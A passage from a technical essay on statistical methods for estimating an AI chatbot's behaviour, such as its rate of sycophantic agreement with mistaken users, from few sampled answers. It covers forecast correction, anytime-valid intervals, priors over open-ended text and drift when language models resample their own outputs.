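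Other methods need even less data from the new model. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) includes the case where the new model has answered no questions from the task, and its answers to other tasks are used instead. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a system that fills in missing benchmark scores from a simple two-factor pattern. The paper notes that scores on a very easy benchmark are easy to guess because almost every model is near the top. A low average error can therefore come partly from benchmarks that hardly distinguish between models.

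In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. Every method saw a new model's answers to 50 questions. When they chose the new models at random from all the models, the plain sample score was off by 4.8 points on average and the best method by 2.7. They then used the weakest half of the models as the stored data and the top 30% as the new models. The sample score's error was 4.6 points, but the error of the method that had done best rose to 12.8. Increasing the sample to 200 questions reduced the sample score's error to 2.0 points but that method's only to 11.1, because more answers did not correct what it had learned from weaker models.

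Developers usually hope a new model will be better than the old ones, so this kind of failure matters in practice. One forecasting method, which used the random sample to correct its own forecasts, still beat the sample score on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, with an average error of 4.0 points.

### Adding back the forecast errors

The correction has four steps:

1. Forecast the answer to every prompt in the bank and average the forecasts.
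2. Draw prompts at random and obtain the chatbot's real answers to them.
3. Subtract the forecast from the real answer for each sampled prompt, which gives the forecast error.
4. Average these errors and add the result to the average forecast.

If the bank has N prompts and the sample has n, the corrected estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ),

where f is a forecast probability of agreement and y is 1 for agreement and 0 for correction. The first sum covers the whole bank and the second covers only the sample.

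Suppose that half of the 1,000 prompts are aggressive and half are gentle, and that the forecasts come from earlier, less sycophantic chatbots.

| Prompts | In the bank | Forecast for each | Agreements if all were run | In the sample | Agreements in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 500 | 0.25 | 300 | 8 | 5 |
| Gentle | 500 | 0.05 | 50 | 12 | 1 |

The true share is 350/1,000, or 0.35, but the average forecast is 0.15. Running 20 prompts and using forecasts for the other 980 would raise the estimate only to 0.153. Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026) warn against this shortcut in *CollabEval* for that reason. In the sample of 20, the average answer is 0.30 and the average forecast is 0.13, so the forecasts are too low by 0.17 on average. Adding 0.17 to the average forecast for all 1,000 prompts, 0.15, gives a corrected estimate of 0.32.

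With only 20 answers, the estimate is not exact, but it is unbiased. Across the whole bank, the forecasts are too low by 0.20 on average. Since every prompt has the same chance of selection, the average error over repeated samples is also 0.20, so the estimate averages 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35, the true value. It would be unbiased however poor the forecasts were.

The same sum can be written as 0.30 + (0.15 − 0.13). The evaluator then starts from the plain sample share and raises it by 0.02 because the sample happened to contain too many gentle prompts. The forecasts are useful because they correctly rank aggressive prompts above gentle ones, even though both forecasts are too low.

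Better forecasts make the estimate more precise. Mozer gives its variance as (1 − n/N)S²/n, where S² is the variance of the forecast errors across the bank. In the example, the standard error falls from 0.106 for the plain share to 0.096, about the same reduction as four more answers would give. Forecasts that ranked gentle prompts above aggressive ones would increase the standard error. To prevent this, the evaluator can multiply the adjustment by λ, which is estimated from the sample. When the forecasts are useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate stays close to the plain share.

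Survey statisticians published this method in 1976 as the difference estimator, and machine learning researchers introduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. Mozer shows that the two formulas are identical.

If the forecaster learns from the sampled answers, its errors on those answers will be too small, and so will the correction. Fisch and colleagues avoid this by dividing the sampled prompts into groups and forecasting each group with a predictor fitted without the new model's answers to that group. Their predictor fills in a table of models and prompts, so it can use a new model's resemblance to one earlier model in mathematics and to another in creative writing. On five text-generation benchmarks, the corrected intervals were up to 30% narrower than ordinary ones, a reduction that would otherwise require roughly twice as many answers.

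Correction helps less when the new model differs from its predecessors. In Zhang and colleagues' test with stronger new models, it reduced the average error by 12.6% with 50 questions and by 2.3% with 200. A plain sample of 100 questions had an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for the corrected estimate from 50. An evaluator testing an unusual model may therefore do better to collect more answers than to improve the forecasts.

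### Choosing questions without losing the guarantee

Forecasts can also guide the choice of questions, provided the evaluator still chooses at random and records the probabilities. If a prompt had probability q of selection on a given draw, its error gets the weight 1/(Nq):

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (yₜ − fₜ)/(Nqₜ).

A prompt with twice the average chance of selection counts half as much. When all chances are equal, q is 1/N and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

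Wu and colleagues built a system on this principle. In effect, it fits an item response model with several traits to stored results. A new AI model's trait levels start from a prior based on earlier models, and the system updates them after each answer. It first favours questions that would reveal most about the new model, then those whose outcomes are most uncertain. Throughout, it spreads a small share of the selection probability evenly across the questions, so that any of them can be chosen. The forecasts can change between draws, and the system uses each answer to correct the forecasts made before that answer arrived.

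The system has an explicit prior and a predictive distribution, but the guarantee does not depend on either. A bad prior wastes questions and widens the intervals, but the estimate remains unbiased. Greedy questioning in the persona study had no such guarantee when its dictionary misrepresented real people.

The tests used about 4,400 models from a public leaderboard. The older half supplied the stored results, and the newer half were treated as new. With complete stored results, the intervals were as narrow as those from uniform sampling with four to five times as many questions. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with about 12,000 questions, 1,500 adaptively chosen questions gave intervals as narrow as about 7,500 uniformly sampled ones.

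The comparison with uniform sampling probably overstates the advantage. In the paper's formula, uniform sampling includes each question independently and divides the number of correct answers by the planned sample size, although the actual size varies. For a model with 50% accuracy, that would double the variance compared with averaging a fixed number of answers. The comparison with the strongest rival method, selected in hindsight for each sample size, is a better guide, and it showed an advantage of 1.8 to 2.4 times. When only 0.1% of the stored results were available, the advantage was small, and it disappeared at the two largest sample sizes.

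The 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time. Coverage was also stable across release dates and levels of accuracy, so the average did not hide poor results for newer or unusual models. However, the guarantee applies only to large samples, because the intervals rely on a normal approximation. Wu and colleagues calculate that, with 1,200 answers, a simple bound valid at any sample size would give an interval of ±1.57 for a score that can only lie between 0 and 1. With 20 answers, the evaluator would be safer using a plain random sample and the exact interval from 0.12 to 0.54.

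### Stopping whenever the answer is clear

Hsu and Shekhar (2026) point out in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that an ordinary confidence interval has its stated coverage only at a sample size chosen beforehand. If an evaluator instead checks the interval after each answer, and stops when it is narrow enough or excludes some unacceptable rate, each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true rate. With ten evenly spaced checks, the probability that at least one ordinary 95% interval misses is about 19%, and with unlimited checks a miss is certain.

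An anytime-valid interval has at least 95% probability of containing the truth at every check simultaneously, so the evaluator can stop for any reason. One way to build such intervals uses imaginary bets. Suppose the evaluator wants to test whether the chatbot's rate in the bank could be 0.10. They open an account with $1, multiply it by 2.8 after each agreement and by 0.8 after each correction. If the rate really were 0.10, the account would not grow on average, because

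0.10 × 2.8 + 0.90 × 0.8 = 1.

By Ville's inequality, the probability that the account ever reaches $20 is then at most 5%. After 6 agreements and 14 corrections, the account holds 2.8⁶ × 0.8¹⁴, or about $21, so the evaluator rules out 0.10. The account for a similar bet against 0.15 holds less than $3, so 0.15 remains possible. The interval contains every rate whose account has never reached $20. It can exclude the true rate only if that rate's account reaches $20, which has a probability of at most 5%.

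This freedom makes the interval wider. In the example its lower end is about 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the exact interval with a fixed sample size. Forecasts can recover some of the lost precision. *CELEUS* (2026) describes a method that bets on the corrected estimates, using a small language model to forecast how a larger one will do. On MMLU, an older knowledge test, it needed 3,242 marked answers to get an interval 5 percentage points wide, while a standard anytime-valid method needed 8,144. A version without forecasts needed 5,110, so more than half of the reduction came from other improvements. The method reduces the number of answers that need marking, but the larger model must still answer every question in the bank in advance.

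The paper also shows that a method can lose its guarantee without anyone noticing. An earlier system, Cer-Eval, used the same answers to group the questions and to compute the intervals, which its theory did not allow for. In a simulated test with a permitted error rate of 5%, its intervals missed the true value 16% of the time, compared with 2% for the new method.

The benefit of adaptive selection is less clear when the evaluator can stop at any time. In Hsu and Shekhar's experiments on artificial data, no rule for choosing questions was always best, and uniform sampling was often competitive. If a question is very unlikely to be selected, its answer gets a very large weight when it is. The bets then have to be small to keep the account from going negative, so the interval narrows slowly.

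Stopping early saves the most answers when the evaluator needs a decision rather than a score. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, tested whether a given model belonged to the top group among 15. They compared models on the same questions, so that hard questions, which lower every model's score, did not obscure the differences between models. Their method needed 46% to 68% fewer answers than an earlier anytime-valid method. The savings depend on how much the models differ in performance, and Ling and colleagues note that separating two models that perform similarly may take almost the whole benchmark.

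### Questions outside the bank

All these guarantees apply only to the prompts in the bank. In the example, half of the prompts are aggressive and the chatbot agrees with 35% of them overall. If only a tenth of real users were aggressive, and the chatbot treated them as it treats the prompts in the bank, it would agree with 15%. An interval that covers 0.35 could still miss 0.15. Wu and colleagues make no claim about users, because test designers often include unusual and deliberately difficult questions. Their guarantee also applies to one model at one time, so it no longer holds once the developer updates the chatbot.

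The guarantee can be extended to a wider population if the bank is a random sample from that population. *CELEUS* adds a margin for this that depends on the size of the bank, not on how many questions the evaluator tests. At the paper's settings, the margin is 4.7 percentage points either way for a bank of 1,000 prompts and 0.4 points for the MMLU bank of 115,700. But nobody can draw a random sample of next year's conversations, and no margin calculated from the bank covers kinds of prompts that the bank doesn't contain.

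Bayesians and defenders of the predictive view reply that these are the cases evaluators usually care about. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot wants to know how it will treat future users. Any answer requires a judgement about how those users' prompts resemble the test prompts, and a prior or predictive distribution makes that judgement explicit. With separate uniform priors for the two kinds of prompt, the 20 answers give forecasts of 0.60 for aggressive users and 0.14 for gentle ones. If the evaluator expects a tenth of users to be aggressive, the overall forecast is 0.19. An evaluator who is unsure of that proportion can give it a distribution too.

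Bayesians also object that 95% coverage describes the procedure, not the sample in hand. A random draw could contain 18 gentle prompts and 2 aggressive ones. The evaluator would see that the sample was unrepresentative, but a plain interval would still be labeled 95%, because coverage is an average over lucky and unlucky draws. Correction with good forecasts reduces this problem, as does drawing a fixed number of prompts of each kind.

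Defenders of sampling can accept that decisions need judgements about the future but still want those judgements kept separate from the measurement. Zhang and colleagues' results support them. Methods that had learned from weaker models were wrong by more than 12 points about stronger ones, and the stored data showed no sign of the error. The evaluator could therefore report two numbers, 0.32 for the bank and 0.19 for expected users. A reader who doubts that a tenth of users will be aggressive would have to reject the second number but could still accept the first.

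## Does prediction avoid the difficulty of priors over open-ended outputs?

So far the evaluator has sorted every reply as agreement or correction before counting. But a chatbot can give more different replies to one prompt than anyone could list. Wang and colleagues argue that an explicit model of the latent properties behind such answers "can be both restrictive and infeasible", and that a language model trained to predict the answers makes such a model unnecessary. They are right that priors over open-ended text are hard to write, but it is less clear that a predictor avoids the need for a prior.

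### A million possible texts

Suppose the chatbot can reply with any of a million texts, and the evaluator treats each text as a category. The obvious extension of the uniform prior is an urn that starts with one ball for each text. After N replies, a text that has occurred n times has probability (n + 1)/(N + 1,000,000) of being the next reply, a formula that goes back to Laplace.

If the first 20 replies all differ, each has a probability of 2/1,000,020 of coming up next. Together they get 0.004%, and the other 99.996% goes to texts the evaluator has never seen. That figure is reasonable for long replies, since a chatbot seldom repeats a whole paragraph word for word, but the data hardly affect it. If the chatbot had given the same text 20 times in a row, its predicted probability would still be only 0.002%, and the evaluator would need 999,998 identical replies before it reached one half.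 There are also far more than a million possible replies, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million two-word replies alone.

Ferguson (1973) wrote in *A Bayesian Analysis of Some Nonparametric Problems* that the Bayesian approach had done poorly on problems of this kind, where the unknown is a whole distribution, because workable priors were hard to find. His solution, now called the Dirichlet process, fixes the total prior weight, α, and spreads it over all possible texts according to a starting distribution. After N replies, the probability that the next one is a new text is α/(α + N). With α = 1 and 20 replies, that is 1/21, or 4.8%.

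This prior adapts quickly to repetition, assigning 95% probability to the same text after 20 identical replies. But after 20 different replies, it assigns only 1/21 to a new text, and so about 95% to an exact repeat of one of the 20, even though the chatbot has not yet repeated anything. Before the test, the prior assigned a probability of about 4 in 10 billion billion to 20 replies all being different, so an evaluator who saw that result should drop the prior.

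### Urns for answers nobody foresaw

The problem of leaving room for unknown outcomes is much older than language models. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Zabell, 1992) traces one method to the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who published it in 1838. The method doesn't require listing the possible outcomes in advance. In its simplest form, an urn starts with a single black ball. Whoever draws the black ball returns it with a ball of a new colour, and whoever draws a coloured ball returns it with another of the same colour. After 20 draws the urn holds 21 balls, one of them black, so the probability that the next draw adds a new colour is 1/21.

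De Morgan gave no real justification for his rule. In 1973, Blackwell and MacQueen, in *Ferguson Distributions Via Polya Urn Schemes*, studied an urn with an unlimited range of colours and proved that the share of each colour converges to a random limit. The distribution of those limits is Ferguson's Dirichlet process. De Morgan's forecasting rule therefore implied a prior, though no one wrote it down for more than a century.

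Zabell also explains why Laplace's approach can't be extended to an unlimited list. A prior that treated infinitely many categories alike would have to give each the same probability, but any positive probability would make the total infinite. Zabell also addresses how someone can assign a probability to a reply they have never imagined. His answer, which builds on work by the mathematician John Kingman, is to assign probabilities only to the pattern of repeats, such as "the first and third replies were the same and the second was different". An evaluator can have an opinion about how often the most common reply will occur without knowing what it will be.

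Kingman proved that if such probabilities depend only on the sizes of the groups, each kind of reply either never recurs or recurs infinitely often. Under the Dirichlet process, every kind recurs infinitely often. This suits short answers, such as the name of a city, but most paragraphs a chatbot writes will never be repeated word for word.

De Morgan's rule does not use the number of different replies, which is also evidence. Fortini and Petrone describe an extension, the Pitman–Yor process, in which the probability of a new text is (α + kd)/(α + N), where k is the number of different texts so far and 0 ≤ d < 1. The table compares the three rules, with α = 1 and d = 0.5.

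| Rule | New text after 20 identical replies | New text after 20 different replies |
|---|---|---|
| A million texts, weight 1 each | 99.998% | 99.996% |
| Dirichlet process, total weight 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Pitman–Yor process | 7.1% | 52% |

Only the Pitman–Yor forecast depends on whether the replies varied. This dependence comes from d, another number the evaluator has to choose or estimate.

A more serious weakness of all three rules is that they treat different texts as unrelated. If the chatbot replies "Yes, you're right", none of them raises the probability of "Yes, that's right". A language model does this easily, which is the best argument for using one as the predictor. The obvious way to fix the urn is to divide each new ball among similar texts. Fortini and Petrone discuss rules of this type for numerical data and report that exchangeability severely restricts them. In the most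 natural version, the possible values must fall into fixed groups that don't overlap, like the bars of a histogram. For text, this would mean sorting all possible replies into groups before the test begins.

### How the grouping changes the forecast

The evaluator usually wants to group the chatbot's replies, because the question is whether the chatbot agrees with mistaken users, not which words it uses. Blackwell and MacQueen note that if someone sorts the colours in their urn into groups, the sequence of groups follows an urn of the same type, in which each group's starting weight is the sum of its colours' starting weights.

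This makes the prior with a million balls look much worse. Suppose half of the texts agree with the user. The urn for agreement then starts with 500,000 balls of each kind, and after 6 agreements in 20, its forecast is 0.499996. An evaluator who meant to express ignorance about the texts has in effect assumed that the chatbot's rate of agreement is almost certainly between 0.499 and 0.501, and 20 answers are too few to change that. With a total weight of 1 divided equally, the urn starts with half a ball of each kind, and the forecast is 6.5/21, or 0.31. This prior is Beta(½, ½), a standard default known as the Jeffreys prior.

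Giving each category a weight of 1 also makes the forecast depend on how finely the evaluator divides the categories. With two categories, agreement and correction, the forecast probability of agreement after 6 agreements in 20 is 7/22, or 0.32. If the evaluator distinguishes three kinds of correction, it falls to 7/24, or 0.29. With 100 kinds of correction, it is 7/121, or 0.06, for the same chatbot behavior.

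The Dirichlet process avoids this because dividing a category also divides its weight, so the total weight on corrections stays the same. But someone still has to choose the starting distribution, including how much weight falls on texts that agree with the user.

### The prior inside a learned predictor

A trained predictor's forecasts may imply a prior, even though using the predictor seems to remove the need to choose one. This is why Fortini and Petrone put "Bayesian learning without the prior" in quotation marks. If the forecasts are exchangeable, they imply exactly one prior, by de Finetti's theorem. De Morgan's urn is an early example. A recent one is the Indian buffet process, a rule for predicting which features a new object will have. Researchers worked out its prior only after the rule was in use.

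In a learned predictor, the prior comes mainly from the training population. Wang and colleagues formalize this by treating each person or object in the historical data as a draw from a prior distribution. People still shape that distribution when they choose which chatbots to include in the data, even though they don't write it as a formula. If the predictor starts out as a general language model, its earlier training on internet text also affects the prior.

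The evaluator can inspect this hidden prior by simulation. Fortini and Petrone point out that simulating long series from a predictive rule, before updating it on any data, gives a sample from its prior. The evaluator could simulate the answers of several thousand imaginary chatbots and plot their rates of agreement. For the earlier urn with 5 "agree" balls and 95 "not" balls, about one chatbot in 2,000 would agree more than 15% of the time. Someone who knew that new chatbots vary more widely could object to the plot, just as they could object to a written prior.

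Ye and Namkoong show mathematically what a poor implicit prior costs. Their bound on the predictor's average extra log loss over T answers has roughly the form

D + C × [log T + log(1/π(θ\*))]/T,

where C is a constant. The predictor can represent some range of systems, and θ\* is the one in that range closest to the system under test. D is the distance between the two, measured in log loss. The last part is the prior term. π(θ\*) is the density that the implicit prior puts at θ\*, so the term is large when the training population contained few systems of that kind.

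The prior for the urn with 5 and 95 balls has a density of about 8 in a billion at a rate of 0.30, whereas the uniform prior has a density of 1. The logarithm in the prior term is therefore 18.6 for the urn and 0 for the uniform prior. On 300 agreements in 1,000 answers, the urn's total log loss is 20.6 higher than that of a forecaster who said 0.30 throughout, and the uniform prior's is 3.3 higher. Almost all of the difference between the two comes from the prior term, but it is only about 0.02 per answer. A good average loss over a long test can therefore hide forecasts that were badly wrong at the start, when the evaluator had to make a decision.

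How quickly a predictor learns about an unusual system depends on how much prior weight it gives to systems of that type. Suppose the training population contained only two types of chatbot, one that agrees with 5% of mistaken users and one that agrees with 30%, and the new chatbot is of the 30% type. Each answer shifts the log-odds towards that type by 0.32 on average. If 1% of the training chatbots were of this type, the predictor needs about 14 answers to consider the two types equally likely. If one in a million were, it needs about 43. The number of answers needed grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds against the type, so even a small prior weight allows fairly quick learning. If no training chatbot was of this type and the predictor doesn't generalise beyond what it saw, it never learns that the new chatbot agrees with 30% of mistaken users.

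The term D covers systems that the predictor can't represent, and more data doesn't reduce it. For example, a predictor might learn from its training data that chatbots always agree with aggressive users at least as often as with gentle ones. Suppose a new chatbot agrees with 10% of aggressive users and 50% of gentle ones. If the two kinds of user are equally common, the closest the predictor can come is 30% for both, and its log loss stays about 0.10 per answer above the minimum.

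Ye and Namkoong conclude that diverse training data matters because it puts weight on more kinds of system. An evaluator could diversify the data by adding records from chatbots prompted to be extremely sycophantic or extremely stubborn, but would then have to decide what share of the records should come from these chatbots. Choosing that share amounts to choosing a prior weight.

### No bad answers in 20

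The prior matters most when the evaluator has not seen the behaviour being predicted. Suppose another chatbot corrects the user on all 20 prompts, and the evaluator wants to know whether it will agree with at least one of the next 1,000 mistaken users. Agreement here stands for any bad answer.

With a uniform prior, the urn starts with one ball of each kind and holds 1 "agree" ball and 21 "not" balls after the test. The probability of 1,000 more corrections in a row is

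21/22 × 22/23 × … × 1020/1021 = 21/1021,

or about 2%, because every other factor cancels. The chance of at least one bad answer is therefore 98%. The same calculation with other starting weights gives very different results.

| Starting weights | Next answer is bad | At least one bad answer in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior: 1 bad, 1 good | 4.5% | 98% |
| Jeffreys prior: ½ bad, ½ good | 2.4% | 86% |
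| Urn learned from 100 earlier chatbots: 1/3 bad, 4/3 good | 1.5% | 73% |
| Total weight 1, with 1% on bad texts | 0.05% | 4% |
| Bayesian bootstrap: no starting weights | 0% | 0% |

The Bayesian bootstrap gives a probability of zero because it can only repeat observed answers, and none of them was bad. An evaluator who chose it to avoid assumptions would be certain that the chatbot is safe. If a million texts each had weight 1 and the same 1% were bad, the probability would be above 99.99%, compared with 4% for a total weight of 1. Those two priors have the same share of bad texts and differ only in how much weight that share gets relative to the data.

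The evaluator can't tell from twenty answers which row is right. If the prompts are a random sample, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate of bad answers is below 14%. That range includes both a rate of 10%, which would make at least one bad answer in 1,000 uses virtually certain, and a rate of one in 100,000, which would make that probability about 1%.

Defenders of explicit priors can fairly say that their approach makes this dependence visible. A learned predictor would output a single number, perhaps 73%, which a user might mistake for a finding about this chatbot, when it would mostly reflect how often earlier chatbots with clean records went on to give a bad answer. That rate is useful if the new chatbot resembles the earlier ones, and the urn in the table learned it from only two answers per chatbot.

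### From strings to meanings

A language model used as a predictor assigns probabilities to strings of words, so the evaluator still has to convert these into probabilities of agreement. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) studies this step. In one example, a language model reads a patient's record and gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. When the prompt is reworded without changing its information, the probabilities become 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase has changed, but the two phrases mean the same thing, and their combined probability is still 0.60.

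Dixon calls the rule that assigns phrases to meanings a semantic map, which includes a category for text that fits none of the chosen meanings. The evaluator has to choose the map in advance, and two defensible maps can give different probabilities from the same language model. In the original test, with 6 agreements and 14 corrections, suppose that three of the corrections were hedges, such as "Many people think so, though sources differ". With a uniform prior on two categories, the forecast probability of agreement is 0.32 if hedges count as corrections and 0.45 if they count as agreement. That gap is larger than the posterior's standard deviation of 0.10, and further testing would not close it.

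Text that fits no category can magnify errors, because the evaluator has to rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Dixon proves a bound on this effect. Suppose errors in sorting and scoring phrases total 0.03. If 80% of the probability falls on text with a recognised meaning, the final probabilities can be wrong by at most 0.075, summed over all the meanings. If only 20% does, the limit is 0.30.

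Many researchers already measure a language model's uncertainty by grouping its answers by meaning. The usual measure, semantic entropy, is computed by sampling several answers to one question, grouping answers that imply each other, and taking the entropy over the groups (*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2026). A variant, kernel language entropy, replaces the strict groups with weighted links between answers, so that two answers can be partly alike.

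Like the Bayesian bootstrap, an estimate of semantic entropy based on the share of answers in each group gives zero probability to any meaning that hasn't appeared. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) notes that the entropy estimated from N answers can't exceed the logarithm of N. With the natural logarithms used here, the limit for 20 answers is 3.0, even if the chatbot's answers are spread evenly over a million meanings and the true entropy is 13.8.

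Low semantic entropy means that the sampled answers mostly agree in meaning, but they can still be wrong. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B wrote three programs that all made the same mistake. Their semantic entropy was zero, and the disagreement appeared only when the researchers pooled them with other programs from an ensemble of models. Zero entropy also doesn't mean that an evaluator knows what the model will do next. After three answers with the same meaning, De Morgan's urn would still give a new meaning a probability of 1/4.

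Grouping alone doesn't turn a language model's word probabilities into sound beliefs about a hidden state. Dixon tested this with artificial cases in which the exact posterior over three states was known. The entropy of two older OpenAI models' probabilities for the permitted responses was essentially uncorrelated with the entropy of the true posterior. He then fit a correction from the models' probabilities to the true ones on 240 cases. On new cases, the entropy of the corrected probabilities correlated at 0.74 with the true entropy. Regions meant to contain the true posterior 90% of the time did so in 94% of new cases for one model and 90% for the other.

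The result is encouraging but depends on conditions that evaluators rarely have. The models could choose from only three responses, so the experiment did not test free text. The correction also requires cases with a known posterior, and nobody knows the correct posterior for a real chatbot's sycophancy. Repeating the same questions would not reveal a bad semantic map. In Dixon's experiment, variation between repeated measurements accounted for less than 2% of the squared error, and repetition didn't remove the rest.

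All three schools have to decide what counts as agreement. Prediction does not remove that need, but it makes the decision easier to revise. An evaluator who has simulated a thousand long series of replies as text can classify them with one map, then another, and compare the results without retraining the predictor. Someone who put a prior directly on the rate of agreement would have to reconsider that prior whenever the definition changed.

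### Scoring forecasts on hidden answers

Explicit priors can be scored on held-out answers once someone turns them into forecasts, as the comparison of personas with classical adaptive tests showed. This weakens the predictive school's strongest remaining argument, which is that anyone can score its forecasts but nobody can check a claim about θ directly. Ye and Namkoong themselves describe the probability a model gives to observed data as a practical check on explicit priors. The advantage of prediction is that the score also serves as the training objective. A developer can improve a predictor on millions of answers without naming any traits, whereas an explicit model improves only within the structure its designer gave it.

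For open-ended text, the evaluator should group replies by meaning and score the forecasts of the groups. The log loss on a whole reply is the loss on its meaning plus the loss on its wording given that meaning. If the meaning contributes 0.6 and the wording 50, a predictor would gain more by cutting its wording loss by 2% than by learning to predict perfectly whether the chatbot would agree. The evidence for the predictive approach mostly avoids this problem. For example, the opinion-poll test by Wang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so the predictor did not have to assign probabilities to free text.

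Scoring can even help with the 0-in-20 problem if the evaluator has long records. Suppose that many earlier chatbots gave no bad answer to their first 20 prompts, and that half of them gave at least one in the next 1,000. Forecasting 98% each time, as the uniform prior does, would give an average log loss of 1.95. The Jeffreys prior's forecast of 86% would give a loss of 1.06, and a forecast of 50% would give 0.69. The Bayesian bootstrap's loss would be infinite. The evaluator would then have a good reason to prefer one set of starting weights to another, and could not have found it by thinking about priors alone.

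However, the records would have to contain more than 1,000 answers from each of many chatbots, and the scores would apply to chatbots like those in the records. If a new chatbot was trained with a different method, a good score on hidden answers from the old ones provides little evidence about the prior term or D.

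## Do language models predict coherently enough?

A good score on hidden answers shows that a predictor forecasts well from real histories, but predictive resampling also requires it to forecast coherently from histories that include its own simulated answers. After a thousand simulated answers, the history is almost entirely the predictor's own output. If the predictor lacks the martingale property, its forecasts drift, and the spread of the simulated futures no longer measures how much the evaluator has yet to learn about the target system.

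### How a small drift distorts the result

A drift can have almost no effect on the score and still add up over a long simulation. Suppose a predictor always puts the probability of agreement one percentage point above the share of agreements so far. At a true rate of 0.30, this adds about 0.0002 to the log loss per answer. In a simulation, however, each simulated answer counts toward the share used for the next prediction. By the time the series is 100 times as long as the real data, the share has risen by 4.6 percentage points on average.

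The method can tolerate less drift when the evaluator has more real data. After 6 agreements in 20, that rise is about half of the posterior's standard deviation of 0.10. After 300 agreements in 1,000, it is more than three times the standard deviation of 0.014, so nearly every simulation would end above the rate the evaluator observed.

Freedom from drift isn't enough either. A predictor that ignored its simulated answers and always forecast 0.30 would have the martingale property, but every long simulation would end at 0.30, as if the evaluator knew the rate exactly. The simulated answers also have to be correlated to the right degree. In the urn with 7 and 15 balls, the probability of agreement on both of the next two prompts is 0.0094 higher than it would be if the answers were independent, and this difference equals the posterior variance of θ. If the answers are exchangeable, the difference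 is the same for the 21st and 22nd prompts as for the 21st and 500th. If the difference changes with the distance between prompts, the predictor doesn't imply any single amount of uncertainty.

### Coin tosses, numbers and patients

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested language models for both problems in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They motivate the tests with an imagined clinical trial that compares a new headache drug with ibuprofen in 100 patients. After 50 patients, the company repeatedly has a language model generate the other 50, one at a time, and uses the results to decide whether to continue the trial. The order of the patients carries no information, but without the martingale property, the forecast for a patient can depend on whether the model generates that patient 51st or 100th. Falck and colleagues call this "introspective hallucination", because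 the model's forecasts change in response to data it made up.

The experiments used simpler data, for which the researchers could calculate the correct Bayesian answer. In the main one, the prompt described a coin with an unknown probability of landing on 1 and listed 20, 50 or 100 independent tosses. The true probability was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Each language model then continued the series 200 times, and the researchers computed two statistics:

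- the average of the first half of the simulated tosses minus the average of the second half, which should be close to zero if there is no drift;
- the difference between how strongly a simulated toss goes with the next one and how strongly it goes with a later one, which should also be close to zero.

They compared both with the range of values that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would produce from the same number of simulations.

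After 50 real tosses, most models stayed within that range over 25 simulated tosses, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Violations were more common over 100 simulated tosses, partly because the test can detect smaller drifts in longer simulations. Chance alone can move the first statistic by nearly 3 percentage points either way over 25 tosses, but by only about 1.4 over 100. The drift itself also got worse. When Llama 2 and Mistral 7B simulated 1,000 tosses after 100 real ones, the results moved steadily towards 1.

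The tests were lenient in one respect, because Falck and colleagues removed outlying series before computing the statistics. They did this because a model that goes wrong on 1% of steps will do so at least once in 63% of 100-step series.

Other kinds of data gave worse results. The researchers gave the models 100 draws from a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a variance of 1, and had them simulate 50 more. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the drift tests. GPT-3.5's simulated numbers had a variance of only 0.71. It should have been at least 1, because the prompt gave the variance as 1 and uncertainty about the mean can only add to it. In a test written as patient records, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted whether people with and without fever had a new disease, and both departed from the Bayesian reference.

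A model can pass a drift test and still give the wrong amount of uncertainty. A further test measured that amount using a fair coin and short simulations, the one setting where all the models showed roughly no drift. The spread of the simulated results should have shrunk at a known rate as the number of real tosses increased. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 it shrank too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few tosses. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came closer to the correct rate.

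All these models are very old. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worst, and they were the only ones with instruction tuning (extra training to follow users' requests). Falck and colleagues suggest that this training may have made the problem worse. If so, greater capability alone would not fix it in newer chat models.

### Answering the same question a hundred times

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for drift in a more ordinary task. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a multiple-choice question and told it to write a list of 100 answers, one letter per line, sampled from its own probabilities. They call this prompted predictive resampling. Because only a few letters were possible, they could read the model's exact probabilities at every step. On a common-sense question, the average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off.

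A steady average is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient. Suppose a model gives A and B equal probability for each of the first two answers, then gives 90% to whichever letter came first. Averaged over many lists, the probability of A is 50% at every step. But in lists that start with A, its probability always rises from 50% for the second answer to 90% for the third.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limit and also use a stricter measure that would detect the jump. For a fixed history of up to eight answers, it compares the forecast for the next answer with the average forecast for later ones. The drift was again greatest at the start of the list. Olmo-3-7B, another open model, showed a similar pattern. When a larger Olmo model repeatedly wrote worked solutions to mathematics and science problems, the solutions' average content also shifted at first and then steadied.

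Two remedies each reduced the drift, and combining them reduced it most. One is to ask the question several times in the ordinary way and put those "seed answers" at the head of the list. The other is to fine-tune the model to make its early forecasts match its own forecasts a few steps later. The table gives accuracy and log loss for Llama-3.1-8B on three benchmarks.

| Method | Common sense | Science | General knowledge |
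|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 78.0%, 3.04 | 80.5%, 2.45 | 61.2%, 5.49 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50.0%, 1.52 | 62.6%, 1.12 | 46.0%, 1.25 |
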